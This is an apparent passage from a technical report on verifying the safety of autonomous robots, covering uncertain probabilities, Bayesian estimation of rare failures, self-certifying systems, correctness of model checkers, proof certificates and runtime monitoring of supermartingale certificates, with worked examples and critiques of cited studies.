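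Vázquez and colleagues created 20 variants in which random changes to the probabilities led to a violation with the unadapted controller. SAVE found a controller without violations in 14 of them. The team describes this as a preliminary evaluation on a deliberately simplified case. It did not use a real ship, and the team leaves a more complete simulation from an industrial partner to future work.

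The limits are far too loose for a safety claim. A ship with a 5.8 per cent chance of a near-catastrophic collision in every situation would still pass the second requirement, since 1 − 0.942^50 ≈ 0.95. The tests show that the adaptation can bring a calculated probability below a chosen limit, but they would be more informative with limits a shipping company might accept.

The way SAVE blocks a situation also makes success easier in the model than at sea. Once the modelled ship stops, it stays in that situation forever and can't reach a failure, so stopping is perfectly safe by definition. A real ship needs time and distance to stop, and another vessel can still run into it. To test whether the adaptation reduces the risk of collision, the model would need to include a probability of failure during and after the stop, and preferably let the ship resume its voyage.

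## Where do the probabilities come from, and can the result be updated in operation?

The probabilities in these models come from tests, simulations, manufacturers' records and guesses. Păsăreanu and colleagues counted TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images, whereas the model of the light-treatment robot uses assumed figures throughout. Even a careful test only approximates the true value, which can shift after deployment as lenses get dirty and people change their habits. Researchers have therefore developed ways to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers, and to revise the ranges while the system is running.

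### A detection rate with a margin of error

The warehouse robot in the four-state model detected obstacles with probability 0.99. If d is its detection rate, its collision probability is:

m = 0.01(1 − d) / (0.11 − 0.01d)

Suppose the maker estimated d = 0.99 by showing the camera 1,000 obstacles, of which it missed ten. Then m is 0.000999, and the robot just meets its limit of 0.001. But the same camera could easily have missed six obstacles or fifteen. A 95 per cent confidence interval for d runs from about 0.982 to 0.995, so m could be between about 0.0005 and 0.0018, and the test does not show whether the robot meets the limit.

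If a better camera missed ten obstacles out of 2,000, the upper end of the range for m would be about 0.0009, and the robot would pass.

The other numbers in the model are uncertain too. If the robot finishes with probability f per step and meets an obstacle with probability o, then m = o(1 − d) / (f + o(1 − d)). If f is between 0.09 and 0.11, and o is between 0.008 and 0.012, the range for m widens to between 0.0004 and 0.0024. If each range is a 95 per cent interval from separate data, the chance that all three contain the true value is only 0.95³, or about 86 per cent, so assuming that all three numbers are at their worst together is less cautious than it may seem. To be 95 per cent confident in the final range, the maker would need intervals of about 98.3 per cent for each number.

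### Parametric and interval models

The formula for m is an example of parametric model checking, in which some probabilities are left as variables and the model checker returns a formula instead of a number. The hard part of the calculation happens once, before the mission, and the robot then only has to put new values into the formula. Zhao and colleagues chose this method for their study of robots in extreme environments because such robots have little time or power for computing. They report that tools can handle parametric Markov chains with thousands of states.

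A formula also shows whether increasing a parameter raises or lowers the result. A higher detection rate d always lowers m, so the ends of the range for d give the ends of the range for m. If a parameter raises the result in one part of its range and lowers it in another, the worst value may be between the ends, and checking only the ends would miss it.

An interval Markov model gives probabilities as ranges, such as "detects the obstacle with probability between 0.982 and 0.995". The model checker computes the highest and lowest results that any values in the ranges can produce, much as it searches for the best and worst policies in an MDP. This avoids long formulas, but it usually treats each range separately. If the same camera appears in two parts of the model, the calculation may use a high detection probability in one and a low one in the other. The resulting range is still safe to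 rely on if the input ranges are right, but it may be wider than necessary.

### Estimating a failure that has never happened

The maker can measure a detection rate by counting misses, but a well-designed robot may never have had a catastrophic failure to count. Zhao and colleagues therefore divide the model into three layers: normal operation, unsafe states such as poor visibility in muddy water, and failures. The robot moves between normal operation and unsafe states often enough to provide data, so only the moves from an unsafe state to a catastrophe have to be estimated without examples.

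If a robot has spent 1,000 steps in muddy water without a catastrophe, a simple count puts the probability of catastrophe at 0 per step, which is too optimistic. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is about 0.003, which is often too high to be useful. Bayesian inference combines the data with a prior, a probability distribution of what engineers believed beforehand. When the data contain no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and engineers rarely have good reasons for choosing one complete distribution over another.

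Conservative Bayesian inference asks them for much less. An engineer might say only, "I am 90 per cent confident that this failure cannot happen in this state." The method then considers every prior compatible with that statement and uses the most pessimistic one. This prior puts the remaining 10 per cent on a single failure probability, close to 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of steps so far without a failure. If the probability were much higher, a failure would probably have happened already, and if it were much lower, it would add little risk. With confidence θ that the failure is impossible, the expected failure probability x satisfies:

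E(x) ≤ (1 − θ) / (θ(n + 1)) × (n/(n + 1))^n

| Confidence that the failure is impossible | Bound after 1,000 clean steps | Bound after 10,000 clean steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 90% | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 99% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

The method is conservative only if the engineer's stated confidence is justified. Raising that confidence from 90 to 99 per cent lowers the bound by the same amount as observing eleven times as many clean steps. A safety case that uses the bound therefore has to justify the 90 per cent, for example with evidence of how rigorously the engineers developed the robot.

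### Turning an underwater valve

Zhao and colleagues applied both kinds of estimate to an underwater vehicle that searches for a valve panel and turns the valves. The model has six states, and the vehicle can search at two speeds. The mission data came from PRISM's simulator, not from a vehicle, although the abstract mentions data from a real deployment. The researchers chose the "true" probabilities using information from PANDORA, a European project on underwater vehicles, and simulated 50 missions, so they could compare the estimates with known values.

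In the first 49 missions, the vehicle made 1,566 search steps at the first speed and found the panel on 85 of them, or 5.4 per cent. Zhao and colleagues had assumed beforehand that the probability was between 1 and 10 per cent, and gave this assumption as much weight as 100 to 300 observations. The revised limits are:

(300 × 0.01 + 85) / (300 + 1,566) = 4.7 per cent

(300 × 0.10 + 85) / (300 + 1,566) = 6.2 per cent

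The true value was 5 per cent. For the catastrophic failure, assuming 90 per cent confidence that it was impossible gave an estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per step in the unsafe state, about three times the true value of 10⁻⁵.

Before the fiftieth mission, these estimates gave a probability of success between 85.7 and 96.1 per cent, and a probability of catastrophe between 0.08 and 0.155 per cent. The on-board program recalculated both during the mission. The ranges widened over the first 100 steps, as the vehicle had the bad luck not to find the panel, and narrowed when it found the panel on step 101.

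Zhao and colleagues intend this widening, so that surprising data make the vehicle's estimates less certain. For example, they initially assumed that a vehicle leaves poor visibility with probability 0.1 to 0.4 per step, again with a weight of 100 to 300 observations. If it left on 30 of the next 100 steps, the range would narrow to 0.15 to 0.375. If it left on 80 of them, the range would become 0.275 to 0.60, slightly wider than at the start. The vehicle can use continued widening as a sign that conditions have changed. However, the new range does not contain the observed frequency of 0.8, so a calculation based on it could still be badly wrong.

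A harder case is a vehicle in muddy water whose sensors fail to detect the mud. It would keep searching at normal speed without finding the panel or recording poor visibility. Zhao and colleagues expect several estimates to conflict with the data at once, which would alert the vehicle, but they do not report an experiment on this case.

### Cleaning the chains of a wind farm

*Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) extended these methods to continuous-time models, where each move has a rate. Its case study is an underwater vehicle that inspects the six chains anchoring a floating wind turbine and cleans them with a water jet if necessary. Each cleaning attempt can succeed, fail or cause catastrophic damage to the vehicle or the chain.

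Failed attempts are common enough to count, so the estimate for them is a weighted average of the observed rate and the engineers' earlier estimate:

rate = (t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

Here n is the number of failures in time t, and λ₀ is the earlier estimate, which the engineers trust as much as observations over time t₀. The engineers give ranges for λ₀ and t₀, so the result is also a range.

Damage is too rare for engineers to estimate its rate by counting, so they state how confident they are that the rate lies in each of several bands. In the wind farm mission, they were about 88 per cent confident that the rate was below 10⁻⁸ per unit of time, and about 10 per cent confident that it was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. The remaining 2 per cent or so covered anything higher. The method then calculates the lowest and highest average rates that any prior compatible with these confidences could give.

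After 1,000 units of time without damage, the highest average is about 8 × 10⁻⁶, almost all of it from the 2 per cent probability given to very high rates. After a million units, it is below 3 × 10⁻⁸. It settles at about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, because the most pessimistic prior puts all of the 88 per cent at exactly 10⁻⁸. Clean operation therefore can't take the estimate below the best band the engineers specified. This is more cautious than starting from a belief that failure is impossible, which lets the bound fall towards zero as clean steps accumulate.

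Zhao and colleagues prove that the calculated range contains the average rate for every prior compatible with the stated beliefs. This is weaker than their claim that the true rate lies within the range. For example, those beliefs allow a true rate of 9 × 10⁻⁸, three times the top of the range, and at that rate a million units of time would still pass without damage with probability 0.91.

### What happened in the simulated mission

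Before each cleaning attempt, the vehicle considers plans for which of the remaining chains to clean. An interval version of PRISM checks whether each plan keeps the probability of catastrophic damage at or below 5 per cent and the expected energy use within what is left in the battery. Among the plans that pass, the vehicle picks one that cleans the most chains.

At the third chain, all eight possible plans passed the check. The vehicle chose the most ambitious one, but its first cleaning attempt failed and used energy, so only seven plans passed the next check. After a second failure, only five did. The vehicle then chose a plan that cleaned fewer of the remaining chains, and its third attempt succeeded. By the time it was cleaning the last chain, it had cleaned three, skipped one and found one that needed no cleaning.

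The vehicle operated only in a simulator. The violations marked in the published example all concern energy, so this run is better evidence that the method can manage a battery than that it can avoid damage. The 5 per cent limit is also loose, because a vehicle that caused catastrophic damage on one mission in twenty would be hard to justify near an expensive wind turbine.

The main alternative is to use a single estimate for each rate. Zhao and colleagues argue that errors in single estimates can grow during the calculation and lead a robot to choose the wrong plan. The warehouse robot supports this concern, since it passes with d = 0.99 even though the data don't settle whether it should. But the mission example has no second vehicle that plans with single estimates, so it cannot show how much their method improves decisions. Zhao and colleagues also call their method superior to calculating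 ranges from confidence intervals because it can use prior knowledge, but this is an advantage only when that knowledge is right.

In separate experiments, Zhao and colleagues tested how wrong assumptions affect the estimate. When the engineers' range contained the true rate, the estimate approached it steadily. When the range was wrong and the engineers had given it a high weight, the estimate needed many more observations to recover. The researchers acknowledge that even partial beliefs can be hard to obtain and that building the model requires expertise. The calculations also take longer as the number of unknown rates grows.

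### Models built from runs of a learned controller

A neural network that steers a robot has no list of rules to copy into PRISM. Modellers can instead run the controller many times, sort the situations it encounters into a manageable number of states, and count how often it moves from one state to another. These frequencies become the transition probabilities of a Markov chain. The TaxiNet study used a related method but took its counts from single images instead of whole runs.

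Suppose 200 runs end without a collision. A chain built from these counts has no transition to a collision, so the model checker returns a probability of exactly 0. The runs show only that the true probability is below about 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and the model makes the answer look more precise without adding any evidence.

Such a model is more useful when a collision requires a combination of events that have occurred only separately. Suppose the robot failed to notice a person on 4 of 200 approaches and braked late on 6 others. No approach included both failures, but the model can combine their rates to give a probability of 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006 that both occur on the same approach.

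However, the two problems may share a cause, as TaxiNet's successive misreadings do. If both occur only in the dark, and a tenth of approaches take place in the dark, their probabilities in the dark are 0.2 and 0.3. The combined probability is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, ten times higher than if the problems were independent. Even at that rate, there is a 30 per cent chance that both problems would never occur together in 200 approaches, so the modeller could easily miss the link in the data.

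The layered model of Zhao and colleagues includes a catastrophe even if no run has ended in one, so it avoids wrongly giving that catastrophe a probability of zero. The top layer can come from a learned controller, while the lower layers come from hazard analysis. Conservative Bayesian inference can then supply the probability of the catastrophe. But the counts in the top layer describe only one version of the controller. If the maker retrains the network, it may behave differently in the same states, so the maker has to collect new runs.

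### When conditions change

Old data can also hide a change in conditions. Suppose the warehouse camera has met 100,000 obstacles and missed 1,000 of them when somebody scratches the lens. The camera now misses 3 per cent of obstacles instead of 1 per cent, and the robot's collision probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003. If the software weights all the data equally, its estimate of the miss rate will still be below 1.5 per cent after another 33,000 obstacles.

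An estimate based on only the latest 1,000 obstacles would react much sooner but be less precise. Even with an undamaged camera, the number of misses would vary enough to cause false alarms. Researchers have proposed giving older data less weight, or using statistical tests to detect a sudden change and restart the estimate. The best choice depends on how quickly conditions are likely to change and how harmful a false alarm would be.

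Both approaches assume that the robot has a record of the obstacles it misses. It can count the obstacles it detects, but a missed obstacle leaves no record unless the robot hits it or another sensor detects it. If neither happens, the camera's miss rate could triple and the estimate would not change. To update the detection rate in operation, the maker needs an independent check, such as a second sensor or regular tests with known obstacles.

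### What a self-certifying system checks

Regulators use the term "self-certification" when a manufacturer declares that its own product meets the rules. Fisher and colleagues extend the term to a system that keeps checking whether the product meets them, on the manufacturer's behalf.

Their design has a central decision-making program, which they call an agent, and four models that it consults:

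- The self model describes each component and how it should behave.
- The safety model contains the requirements and assumptions from the safety case.
- The task model lists what the system has to do.
- The interaction model covers what the system must tell people and how they can intervene.

Monitoring programs check these descriptions against what happens while the system operates. For example, the self model may list a sensor's rate as 20 readings a second. If the rate drops to ten, the agent can notify the operator, change the mission or rely on other sensors. The design also includes forecasts of how long worn parts will last, so the system can act before they break.

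Fisher and colleagues illustrate the process with a drone that must send its status to the ground at least once a second. Its antenna is damaged, and a monitor reports that the drone can no longer meet this requirement. The agent then checks what still works. If the antenna has only lost the ability to receive, the drone can keep flying and sending its status. Otherwise it may find another way to communicate or reconfigure its software. If nothing works, it makes an emergency landing.

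The monitor concludes more than the self model justifies. In the model's formula, the antenna is working if and only if the drone can both send and receive. A drone with a damaged antenna might therefore still be able to send, but the monitor infers that it cannot. This error is cautious, and the agent corrects it, but a similar error in the other direction could hide a real fault. Fisher and colleagues want engineers to verify the monitors formally, which should be easier than verifying the whole system because monitors are simpler. They expect engineers to write the first monitors by hand, because extracting requirements automatically from a long, informal safety case would be very difficult.

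The antenna check uses logic without probabilities. The methods for the valve and wind farm missions could extend it by recalculating the chance of failure as data arrive. In both of those studies, the checking program is separate from the robot's main planner, so an error in the planner need not affect it. The program and planner may still share sensors, so one faulty sensor could cause errors in both.

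Any response to a failed check also needs its own safety analysis. The valve study leaves the details of aborting or restarting a mission to later work. An emergency landing may be sensible over an empty field and dangerous over a crowd, so the safety case has to cover the landing as well as the decision to land.

### Keeping the safety case up to date

The safety case also has to be updated with new results. Updating its evidence and argument while the system is in use is called dynamic assurance. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes a way to link safety measurements from operation to the risk assessment behind the safety case, using autonomous aircraft taxiing as its example. Engineers choose safety indicators, measure them and revise the risk assessment based on the results. *A Dynamic Assurance Framework for an Autonomous Survey Drone*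 (Ryan, Shahbeigi and colleagues, 2024) bases its proposed framework on probabilistic model checking with PRISM.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a ground vehicle that inspects a nuclear storage facility by visiting four places and measuring the radiation at each. A supervising program should slow the vehicle down after a warning-level reading and stop it after a critical one. In the PRISM model, the vehicle enters a forbidden zone with probability 0.01 on each move. If it does not, the next reading is critical with probability 0.02 and at warning level with probability 0.08. These values are fixed, and the study does not report a run on a real vehicle.

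The framework's three phases cover design, operation and later changes to the system. So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have put only the design phase into practice. Their program, PRISM2GSN, runs PRISM whenever an engineer saves the file containing the properties. It then writes a new argument in Goal Structuring Notation, with a goal for each property and PRISM's result as the evidence. The engineer then adds notes by hand for the later phases, such as how low confidence in a claim can fall before somebody has to review it.

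The program reacts to changes in the property file, but the probabilities are in a separate model file. If an engineer raised the 0.01 probability after an incident in the facility, the safety case would keep the old result until somebody saved the property file again. To follow changes in operation, the program would need to watch both files.

Automatic updating also reproduces any mistakes in the properties or the model. One property is supposed to guarantee that critical radiation always puts the vehicle into emergency mode. Its formula is:

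P≥1 [ F (critical reading ∧ emergency mode) ]

The formula requires every mission to encounter critical radiation. Most missions in the model encounter none, so the formula is false even if the supervising program works perfectly.

A more serious problem is that the printed model treats driving on and switching to emergency mode as separate commands, and PRISM chooses between available commands at random in this kind of model. After a critical reading, the vehicle is therefore as likely to drive to the next place as to stop. The printed code gives a 93.2 per cent probability of completing the mission, but the figure would be 90.4 per cent if every critical reading stopped the vehicle. Running PRISM again would not correct this error.

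### Can a renewed calculation replace a regulator's review?

The strongest practical argument for letting a system check itself is speed. An underwater vehicle cannot wait for an official to review its safety case between two attempts to clean a chain. If a calculation shows that the vehicle is still within the stated range of conditions its approval covers, a new review each time would delay the work and add little safety. An authority could approve the method of updating in advance, including the model, the limits and the response when a limit is exceeded.

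Updating the probabilities in operation works best when it makes the system more careful. If the warehouse robot's estimated detection rate falls, the approved rules could require it to drive slowly. A false alarm would then delay the robot. If the estimate rises, the rules need not let the robot exceed the speed originally approved. If the higher estimate were wrong, driving faster could injure somebody, so a person should review the evidence first.

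A reviewer can also question choices that the calculation does not check, such as the model and the starting beliefs. The maker selects both and has a commercial interest in keeping the robot in operation. An on-board program cannot judge whether the engineers' stated confidence is justified, but a reviewer can ask for their reasons.

New data also cannot add a missing hazard to the model, such as a collision with one of the forklift trucks that a warehouse has just started using. Fisher and colleagues note that existing approval processes often assume a fixed set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand. Self-certification relies on the same assumption when it takes its requirements from the original safety case. The approval would therefore also have to require the warehouse operator to report changes such as new vehicles, so that somebody can decide whether the model still fits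 the warehouse.

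## How can anyone check that the model checker is right?

A model checker can return a wrong probability even when every number in the model is right. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Schäffeler, 2025) lists four possible kinds of cause: programming bugs, mathematically unsound methods, rounding errors, and faults in third-party software such as commercial solvers for linear programs. Some of these errors are hard to find by testing. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports an omission in the published pseudocode for sound value iteration, a method meant to be safer than the default one. The omission causes problems on only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set.

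### Stopping too early

Value iteration, the default method, starts with 0 for every state except the collision and applies the equations in rounds. One simple rule is to stop when no value changes by more than 0.001 in a round. For the fast robot in the obstacle example, with all states updated together, the calculation is very short:

| Round | Moving | Facing an obstacle | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
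| Start | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The program stops after the second round and reports a collision probability of 0.0001. The true value is 0.000999, about ten times as high. In the long run, each round closes only about a tenth of the remaining gap, so the estimate would have kept rising in small steps for many more rounds.

A stricter limit of 10⁻⁶ brings the result to within 1 per cent of the true value, but even that error can make a failing system pass. If the robot's detection rate were 0.98995, its collision probability would be 0.001004, above the requirement of 0.001. The program would stop at about 0.000996 and report that the robot meets the requirement.

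Kohlen and colleagues point out that no stopping limit is strict enough for every model. Suppose a robot collides with probability 10⁻⁷ in each step, finishes with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise carries on. It is as likely to collide as to finish, so its collision probability is 0.5. But after one round the calculated value is 10⁻⁷, and the program stops there because the value has changed by less than 10⁻⁶.

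### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration solves this problem by running value iteration twice. One run starts from 0 as before, and its values rise. The other starts from 1 for every state except "finished", and its values fall. The true probability always lies between the two, so the distance between them is the largest possible error.

For the moving robot, the upper value falls from 1 to 0.90, then to 0.811. After 67 rounds the two values are less than 0.001 apart, and the probability must lie between 0.000998 and 0.00192. This range is correct, but it does not show whether the robot meets its limit of 0.001. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) therefore allows the answer "unknown" as well as true and false. The upper value drops below 0.001 only after 133 rounds, because the robot only narrowly meets the limit.

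Kohlen and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of rounds needed. For this model, the bound is 688 rounds to reach a gap of at most 0.001, about ten times as many as the method actually needs. They report that the method usually converges much faster than the bound suggests.

The upper run can get stuck if the model contains a loop that a policy can follow for ever. Suppose the robot can also stand still, and the program is looking for the highest collision probability. Standing still leads back to the same state, so this action always has the state's current value. If the upper run starts at 1, the maximum therefore stays at 1 in every round. To prevent this, before it starts, the program has to find all groups of states in which some policy can remain for ever and merge each group into a single state, a step complicated enough that it could have bugs too.

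An error of 10⁻⁶ is a thousand times larger than the 10⁻⁹ probability typical of aviation requirements. For such requirements, the program should limit the relative error, which is the error as a fraction of the result.

### Rounding errors and exact arithmetic

Both runs are reliable only if the arithmetic is accurate. Computers usually store numbers in binary with about 16 significant digits, and many ordinary decimals, such as 0.89, have no exact binary form. If the program rounds each result to the nearest number it can store, the lower value may end up above the true probability, or the upper value below it.

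Directed rounding prevents this. The program rounds every result down in the lower run and up in the upper run, so rounding can widen the range but never push the true value out of it. Kohlen and colleagues built a version of interval iteration that does this and proved it correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Their proof runs from the mathematical definition of an MDP down to low-level code. It guarantees that the two results enclose the true probability, but not that they come close together, because rounding can stop them from converging.

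The verified code, built into the existing model checker mcsta, reached a gap of 10⁻⁶ on all 49 benchmark problems, which had between a million and 100 million states. It was about as fast as the unverified versions, which is notable because verified programs are often far slower than ordinary ones. However, the proof covers only the iteration. The code that reads the model, merges the loops and converts the probabilities into binary numbers remains unverified.

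Alternatively, a program can calculate with fractions and return the obstacle robot's exact collision probability, 1/1001. But the fractions can become very long. In this example, each round of value iteration can add two decimal places, so the numbers may have 200 decimal places after 100 rounds. Exact programs therefore tend to use policy iteration, which needs far fewer rounds but has to solve a system of equations in each one.

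### A certificate for the obstacle example

A proof certificate makes it possible to check the answer without trusting the program that produced it. For the obstacle robot, it can consist of one number for each state:

- moving: 0.001
- facing an obstacle: 0.011
- collision: 1
- finished: 0

To check the certificate, one puts these numbers into the right-hand side of the equations, once:

moving: 0.89 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.011 = 0.001

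facing an obstacle: 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.01099

Neither result is higher than the number assigned to that state. This proves that a moving robot collides with probability at most 0.001.

The certificate is an upper bound because value iteration from 0 never rises above it. Every value starts at or below the certificate's number for that state. The equations only add and multiply by positive numbers, so lower inputs can't give higher outputs. After one round, the iteration's values are therefore no higher than the results of applying the equations to the certificate, which are no higher than the certificate. The same holds after every later round. The iteration approaches the true probability, so the true probability can't exceed the certificate either.

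No such certificate exists for a false claim. With a limit of 0.0009, for example, the obstacle state's number would have to be at most 0.0099 to meet the first condition and at least 0.010891 to meet the second.

The method also covers choices. If the robot can drive slowly as well, the certificate needs a number for facing an obstacle in slow mode, and 0.002 works:

moving slowly: 0.94 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.00096

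facing an obstacle in slow mode: 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.001999

Both speeds now pass the check, which took five numbers and a few multiplications. The limit of 0.001 therefore holds for all of the infinitely many possible policies, including those that switch between speeds or choose at random.

### Why lower bounds need more

The corresponding check for a lower bound, that no value falls, is not sufficient. If every state is assigned 1, including "finished", the values pass this check. A finished robot stays finished, so its equation is x = x, which 1 satisfies. The moving state gives 0.89 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 1, and the obstacle state gives 0.99 + 0.01 = 1. But 1 is not a valid lower bound on the probability of collision, because the robot does not collide on every mission.

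The false certificate works because it gives "finished" a positive value although no path leads from there to a collision. Chatterjee and colleagues rule this out by giving each state a second number, a rank, which is at least the number of moves on a shortest path to the target, here collision. The ranks are 0 for collision, 1 for facing an obstacle, 2 for moving and infinity for finished. Every state except collision must have a rank at least one higher than the lowest rank among its possible next states, and only states with finite rank may have a positive value. Because "finished" has infinite rank, its value must be 0.

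With these ranks, the values 0.00099 for moving and 0.0109 for facing an obstacle form a valid lower certificate. Together, the lower and upper certificates prove that the collision probability is between 0.00099 and 0.001.

Lower bounds are even harder to certify when the robot can choose its actions. If it can stand still, that action gives the equation x = x, which any value satisfies, just as "finished" did. To prove that some policy reaches the target with at least a certain probability, the certificate must show a route that makes progress. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore count distances using only actions whose expected value is at least the value of the current state. They also use similar conditions to certify averages, such as expected time or energy use.

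### How well do the certificates work in practice?

Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that a valid certificate guarantees its bounds. They used Isabelle to turn the proved definitions into a checking program that calculates with exact fractions. They also extended Storm to produce the certificates. Checking these certificates exposed bugs in the new code, which the team fixed.

They tested several methods on 447 problems, most from a standard benchmark set. Each run was limited to 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory.

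| Method | Valid certificate | Invalid certificate | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact policy iteration | 351 | 0 | 96 |
| Interval iteration, ordinary rounding | 171 | 225 | 51 |
| Interval iteration, directed rounding | 249 | 147 | 51 |
| Interval iteration, directed rounding and smoothing | 338 | 44 | 65 |

Interval iteration with ordinary rounding produced more invalid certificates than valid ones. A tiny rounding error can invalidate a certificate even when its bound is true, so this does not mean that more than half the answers were badly wrong. In the obstacle example, the moving state meets its condition with exact equality, so storing 0.011 as a very slightly larger number could make the check fail. Smoothing reduces this problem by mixing part of each old value into the new one, which keeps the values moving steadily in one direction but slows the calculation.

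At least one of the methods in the first and last rows produced a valid certificate for 396 of the 447 problems. For the other 51, or 11 per cent, users would still have to trust the model checker or try something else.

Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as an ordinary run with exact policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long with the smoothed interval method. Also running the verified checker roughly doubled the time again, and some more runs exceeded the limits. The checker took a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states, and usually less than 30 seconds for a million. Above 10 million states, Storm usually ran out of time before producing a certificate.

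These limits would allow certificates for models the size of the welding cell controller, which has 21,670 states. They would exclude the largest models of the Glasgow drones, which had hundreds of millions of states. The early ACAS X table falls in between, with 4.8 million states. A certificate might have been most useful there, because the table's probabilities came from a purpose-built program and a certificate could have confirmed them without anyone inspecting the program.

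Developers can prove the model checker itself correct, or they can have it produce a certificate with each answer for a simpler program to check. Verified code gives a guarantee every time it runs and needs no certificate, but if developers find a faster method, they have to prove the new code correct as well. With certificates, they can change the solver as often as they like, because only the simpler checker needs a proof. Kohlen and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but note that a checker has to read the whole model as well as the certificate, which may limit its speed. Chatterjee and colleagues found that reading the files took most of their checker's time.

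### Farkas certificates and several requirements at once

Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019), in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, had already derived certificates from Farkas' lemma, a theorem about when a system of linear inequalities has a solution. For an upper limit that must hold under every policy, their conditions amount to the same check, so 0.001 and 0.011 also form a Farkas certificate for the fast robot. To prove that at least one policy meets a limit, they assign a number to each action in each state instead of one to each state.

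One way to certify a result assumes that, whatever the policy does, the system can always reach one of two final outcomes. A robot that may stand still forever breaks this assumption, so a program has to remove such loops first, and the certificate does not show that the program removed them correctly. Fixed-point certificates use ranks to avoid depending on this step.

Farkas certificates can also explain a result. If a certificate for a lower bound gives some states the value 0, engineers can delete those states and the rest of the model still reaches the bound. For a robot that collides too often, this smaller model shows which situations are enough to cause the violation. Finding the smallest such part is computationally hard even for Markov chains without loops, so Funke and colleagues also developed faster methods that look for a small part without guaranteeing that it is the smallest.

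Many designs have several requirements, for example that the robot delivers its goods with probability at least 0.9 and collides with probability at most 0.001. Separate certificates for the two limits might rely on different policies, one that delivers reliably and one that never moves. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) presents certificates that a single policy meets all the requirements. The certificates also cover tasks that never end, such as visiting two places again and again. For these tasks, they establish which groups of states the system can remain in for ever, which requirements each group satisfies, and how likely the system is to reach the right groups. Baier, Chau and colleagues implemented the method in a tool based on Storm.

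In *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games*, Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026) extend certificates to stochastic games, where the surroundings may work against the robot. Their certificates describe a set of permitted actions, so a controller can respond to new information by choosing among them and still keep the guaranteed probability. So far they have a proof-of-concept tool and a case study.

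### Certificates for continuous states

The certificates above assign numbers to a finite list of states, but a real robot's position and speed vary continuously. A supermartingale certificate instead uses a function that assigns a number to every possible state. In one common form, the function is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its average value after the next step is never higher than its current value. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the function's value at the start. If that value is 0.001, for example, reaching unsafe states more than one time in a thousand would raise the average above 0.001, which the last condition rules out.

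Suppose an unmanned boat is 100 metres from some rocks. Each minute its distance from them changes by a random amount, normally distributed with an average of +1 metre and a standard deviation of 5 metres. For a distance of x metres, take the function:

f(x) = e^(−0.08x)

The function equals 1 at the rocks, and its average value stays the same from one minute to the next. At 100 metres from the rocks it equals e⁻⁸, so a boat that starts there hits them with probability at most 0.00034, no matter how long it stays in the area.

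A model checker could not handle this boat directly, because there are infinitely many possible distances. It would first need a grid, which introduces errors, as in ACAS X. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) presents certificate functions as attractive mainly because they avoid building this finite model, which can become extremely large. But someone has to find a suitable function. Abate describes training a neural network on samples of the system's behaviour, then using an automated solver to check that the network satisfies the conditions in every state, not just the sampled ones.

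If a model checker completes its calculation for a finite model, it returns the probability or bounds on it. A search for a certificate function, by contrast, can fail even when the system is safe, because it may miss a suitable function. A valid function may also give a limit far above the true risk.

### Monitoring a certificate in operation

Like a model checker's result, a supermartingale certificate depends on the model. If a current halves the boat's average drift away from the rocks to 0.5 metres a minute, the function above is no longer valid. The corresponding function for the new drift gives a limit of e⁻⁴, or 1.8 per cent, more than 50 times the original.

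*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect such changes. In its example, a robot moves 0.01 towards a target with probability 3/4 at each step and slips back 0.01 with probability 1/4. Its distance to the target falls by 0.005 per step on average, which proves that it will eventually arrive. On a slope the robot slips more often, and the proof may no longer apply.

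A single slip doesn't show that the assumed slip rate is wrong, so the monitor collects evidence by placing imaginary bets. It starts with one unit of money and decides before each step what share to stake. In the example, it wins three quarters of the stake if the robot slips and loses a quarter of it if the robot steps forward. If the slip rate is 1/4, as assumed, these bets are fair and no betting strategy makes money on average. The monitor raises an alarm if its money grows to 20 units. A fair or losing game reaches 20 times the starting sum with probability at most 1/20, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however long the robot runs.

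If half the money is staked each time, a slip multiplies the total by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. On a stretch where the robot slips half the time, the total would typically reach 20 units after about 30 steps.

An alarm means the certificate's condition no longer holds, but the robot may still arrive. If the slope raises the slip rate to 0.35 at its steepest point, the robot still moves forward on average and arrives, although more slowly than the certificate requires. On the steepest slope in the example, the robot always slips back at the halfway point, so it can never pass it. The monitor might raise an alarm in both cases, so an operator would have to find out which applies.

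The monitor has no matching guarantee of detecting every change. Giacobbe and colleagues report that it worked well on a range of published benchmarks, and that giving more weight to recent and nearby observations helped it find local problems. The monitor must also be able to observe the system's state. If a camera fails to detect a person and no other sensor does either, the monitor has no record of that person to check against the model.

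### Use on real systems, and what remains unchecked

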